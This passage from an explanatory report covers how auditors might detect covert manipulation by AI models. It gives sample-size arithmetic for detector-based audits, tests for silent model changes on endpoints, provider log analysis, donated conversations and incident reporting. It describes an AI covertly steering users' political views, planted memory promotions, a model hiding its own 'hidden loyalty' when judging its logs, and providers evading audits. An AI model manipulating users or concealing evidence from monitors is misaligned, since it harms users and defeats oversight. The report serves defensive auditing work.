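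The group should also decide in advance which banks it suspects. If it tested each of 100 banks at the usual 5% significance level, about five would appear to gain or lose favour by chance. It should therefore check any surprising result on a fresh set of replies before anyone is accused.

### How many replies an audit needs

A detector that is too unreliable to judge a single reply can still help compare two systems. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and assumes a detector with a true positive rate of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.10. GPT-4.1 achieved these rates when researchers told it which kind of manipulation to look for.

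This detector would flag 10% of the replies from a clean system. If another system manipulated users in 1% of its replies, the share flagged would be:

0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.1078, or 10.78%

The number of replies needed from each system to detect this gap of 0.78 percentage points is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.1078 × 0.8922) / 0.0078² ≈ 24,000

The sample-size calculation uses 1.96 to limit the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 to give an 80% chance of finding a real one. If the system manipulated users in 10% of its replies, the auditor would need about 300 replies from each system. At 0.1%, the auditor would need about 2.3 million from each, but an automated audit could manage only 48,000 in total.

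A better detector greatly reduces the number of replies needed. With the error rates of the best advertising detector in its hardest test (0.2% false positives and 1.2% of ads missed), about 1,100 replies from each system would reveal covert ads in 1% of replies. Having a specific suspicion also helps. If a clean assistant recommended a particular bank in 20% of its replies and the suspect assistant did so in 30%, counting the recommendations in about 290 replies from each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

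The calculation assumes that the reference system does not manipulate users, that both systems receive the same questions and that the replies are independent. It also assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate on both systems, which is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the second system does not manipulate users either but writes more enthusiastically, and the detector wrongly flags 10.78% of its replies. The audit would produce the same result, and collecting more replies would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. People should therefore read a sample of replies from both systems without knowing which system wrote them.

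### Tests for silent model changes

Researchers have also developed narrower tests that check whether a company has changed the model behind an interface without saying so. These tests monitor endpoints, the addresses where developers send requests to a model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested services that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. Because Meta had released the weights, the researchers could generate replies from the original models and check whether the services' replies differed by more than chance. Across a range of alterations, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change, using an average of ten samples per prompt. In summer 2024, replies from 11 of 31 endpoints differed from those of Meta's originals. A service might have compressed a model to save money, so a difference is not evidence of manipulation.

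Outsiders don't have a closed model's original weights, but they can compare its current behaviour with its past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this with the single-letter prompt "x". Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some endpoints report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them over many requests and measured how far the averages had moved. To check whether chance could explain a gap, they shuffled the old and new measurements together many times and counted how often a gap that large appeared.

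Checking an endpoint every hour this way would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no way to confirm the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

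*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects changes to a model from its ordinary output alone. The researchers avoided relying on token probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported them. They set the model to choose its most likely token, then look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied. To find these prompts, they send random inputs three times each and keep those that give more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens may start to produce only one. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests.

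A dishonest provider could try to recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this by using prompts that resemble normal traffic. It also considers a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests, but the auditor needs full access to a reference model. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of two collections of text, and its experiments include collections where only some of the text comes from a different model.

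None of these tests can show why a model changed. Both Chauvin papers cite the unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt as a reason for monitoring, but the 2026 paper also cites infrastructure bugs that worsened Claude's answers for weeks in 2025. Innocent changes are probably far more common than manipulative ones, so most alerts would not be signs of manipulation.

The tests might also have missed the Grok edits, because those edits affected the version of Grok on X, and a company can add an instruction to its consumer product without adding it to its developer endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues see their method as a cheap alarm that can prompt a fuller investigation. For covert manipulation, that investigation would be a repeated-query audit of the product itself.

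### What outside audits miss

Test accounts miss preferences planted in real users' memories, and a few invented traits are a poor substitute for years of conversations.

Personalised manipulation can also cancel out in aggregate data. In the eight-week stealth persuasion experiment, the chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), so an auditor who pooled the replies would have seen arguments on both sides and might have called the chatbot balanced. To detect the manipulation, the auditor would have had to set up test accounts that supported or opposed UBI and analyse the two groups separately.

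Even then, the auditor would have needed patience. Velez and colleagues found that UBI came up in an average of only 3.0 conversations per participant when the chatbot favoured it, and 1.8 when the chatbot opposed it. Asking about jobs or taxes would have produced mentions sooner, but only an auditor who already suspected an economic agenda would have known to ask.

Manipulation with rarer triggers is even harder to detect. An instruction might apply only in one town or during the last weekend before an election. An audit that ran in another place or ended a week earlier would miss it, however many replies it collected.

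### What a provider's logs can show

The provider's logs cover real users, including those with unusual histories, and can show what the assistant told them on any given day. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes how the company used a privacy-preserving tool, Anthropic Insights, to analyze 250,000 conversations from one week.

A researcher gives the tool a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The tool then groups similar answers, and the researcher sees only the groups and their sizes. To protect users' privacy, the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, according to an appendix Anthropic published about it.

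The analysis found that 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. About 0.002% included requests that broke Anthropic's election rules, and 0.01% asked for voting advice. Both of these last figures are rough estimates because they represent at most about five and 25 conversations in the sample, respectively.

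Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known contests. An auditor with limited resources should therefore test most often just before a vote, and include obscure contests, where voters have little other information.

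These figures describe what people asked Claude, not whether its answers favoured anyone. The same tool could in principle count how often Claude recommended a candidate or a product, and the company could compare the counts before and after each change to the system prompt. But the rule that removes small groups might also remove a campaign aimed at a few dozen people. Having Claude judge its own conversations is also risky, because a model with a hidden loyalty might overlook evidence of it.

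### When the provider is the suspect

A provider's own analysis is least useful when the provider is suspected of manipulation, because it controls the logs, chooses the questions and decides what to publish. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. Outside analysts often depend on the provider too. For example, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic chose to release.

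Independent access to conversation data would reduce reliance on AI companies to monitor their own systems. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that could help people misuse Claude, so the teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

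None of the teams was looking for covert manipulation, and the arrangement would have to change before it could support such a search. Anthropic chose the partners, who never saw the raw conversations and so could not easily tell when Claude had misclassified something. A company with a secret sponsor might also claim that the sponsorship contract was confidential information. An auditor investigating a suspect provider would need a right of access that did not depend on the provider's goodwill, and a way to check the original replies.

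Users can donate their conversations directly to researchers, without going through the provider. These conversations reflect real memories and personalisation, and researchers can put the same questions to a reference system for comparison. However, volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, and their chats may reveal private details about themselves and other people. Existing public collections are not a good substitute. Anthropic's partners tested their questions on WildChat, which contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude usually handles. Some of those questions then produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations.

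Donations also work poorly against narrow targeting. If 240 volunteers each gave 100 replies, researchers would have the 24,000 they needed in the example above. But if the operator were steering only one user in 1,000, the volunteers would have about a one-in-five chance of including even one of its targets.

Incident reporting can start with a single user who notices something odd. Rao and colleagues find that people are currently unsure where to report a model's behaviour, that databases use different criteria, and that reporting relies heavily on news coverage. This makes blunt failures, such as Grok's, more likely to be reported than steering that nobody notices.

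The databases can also record attempts as harms. The OECD entry on the links that planted promotions in assistants' memories lists the harm as having already happened, although Microsoft had counted only attempts.

A report would be more useful if it included the user's question, the full reply, the date and any relevant memory entries, so an auditor could try to reproduce the behaviour. A single strange recommendation is weak evidence of manipulation, but 50 similar reports about the same bank would help an auditor decide which questions to ask.
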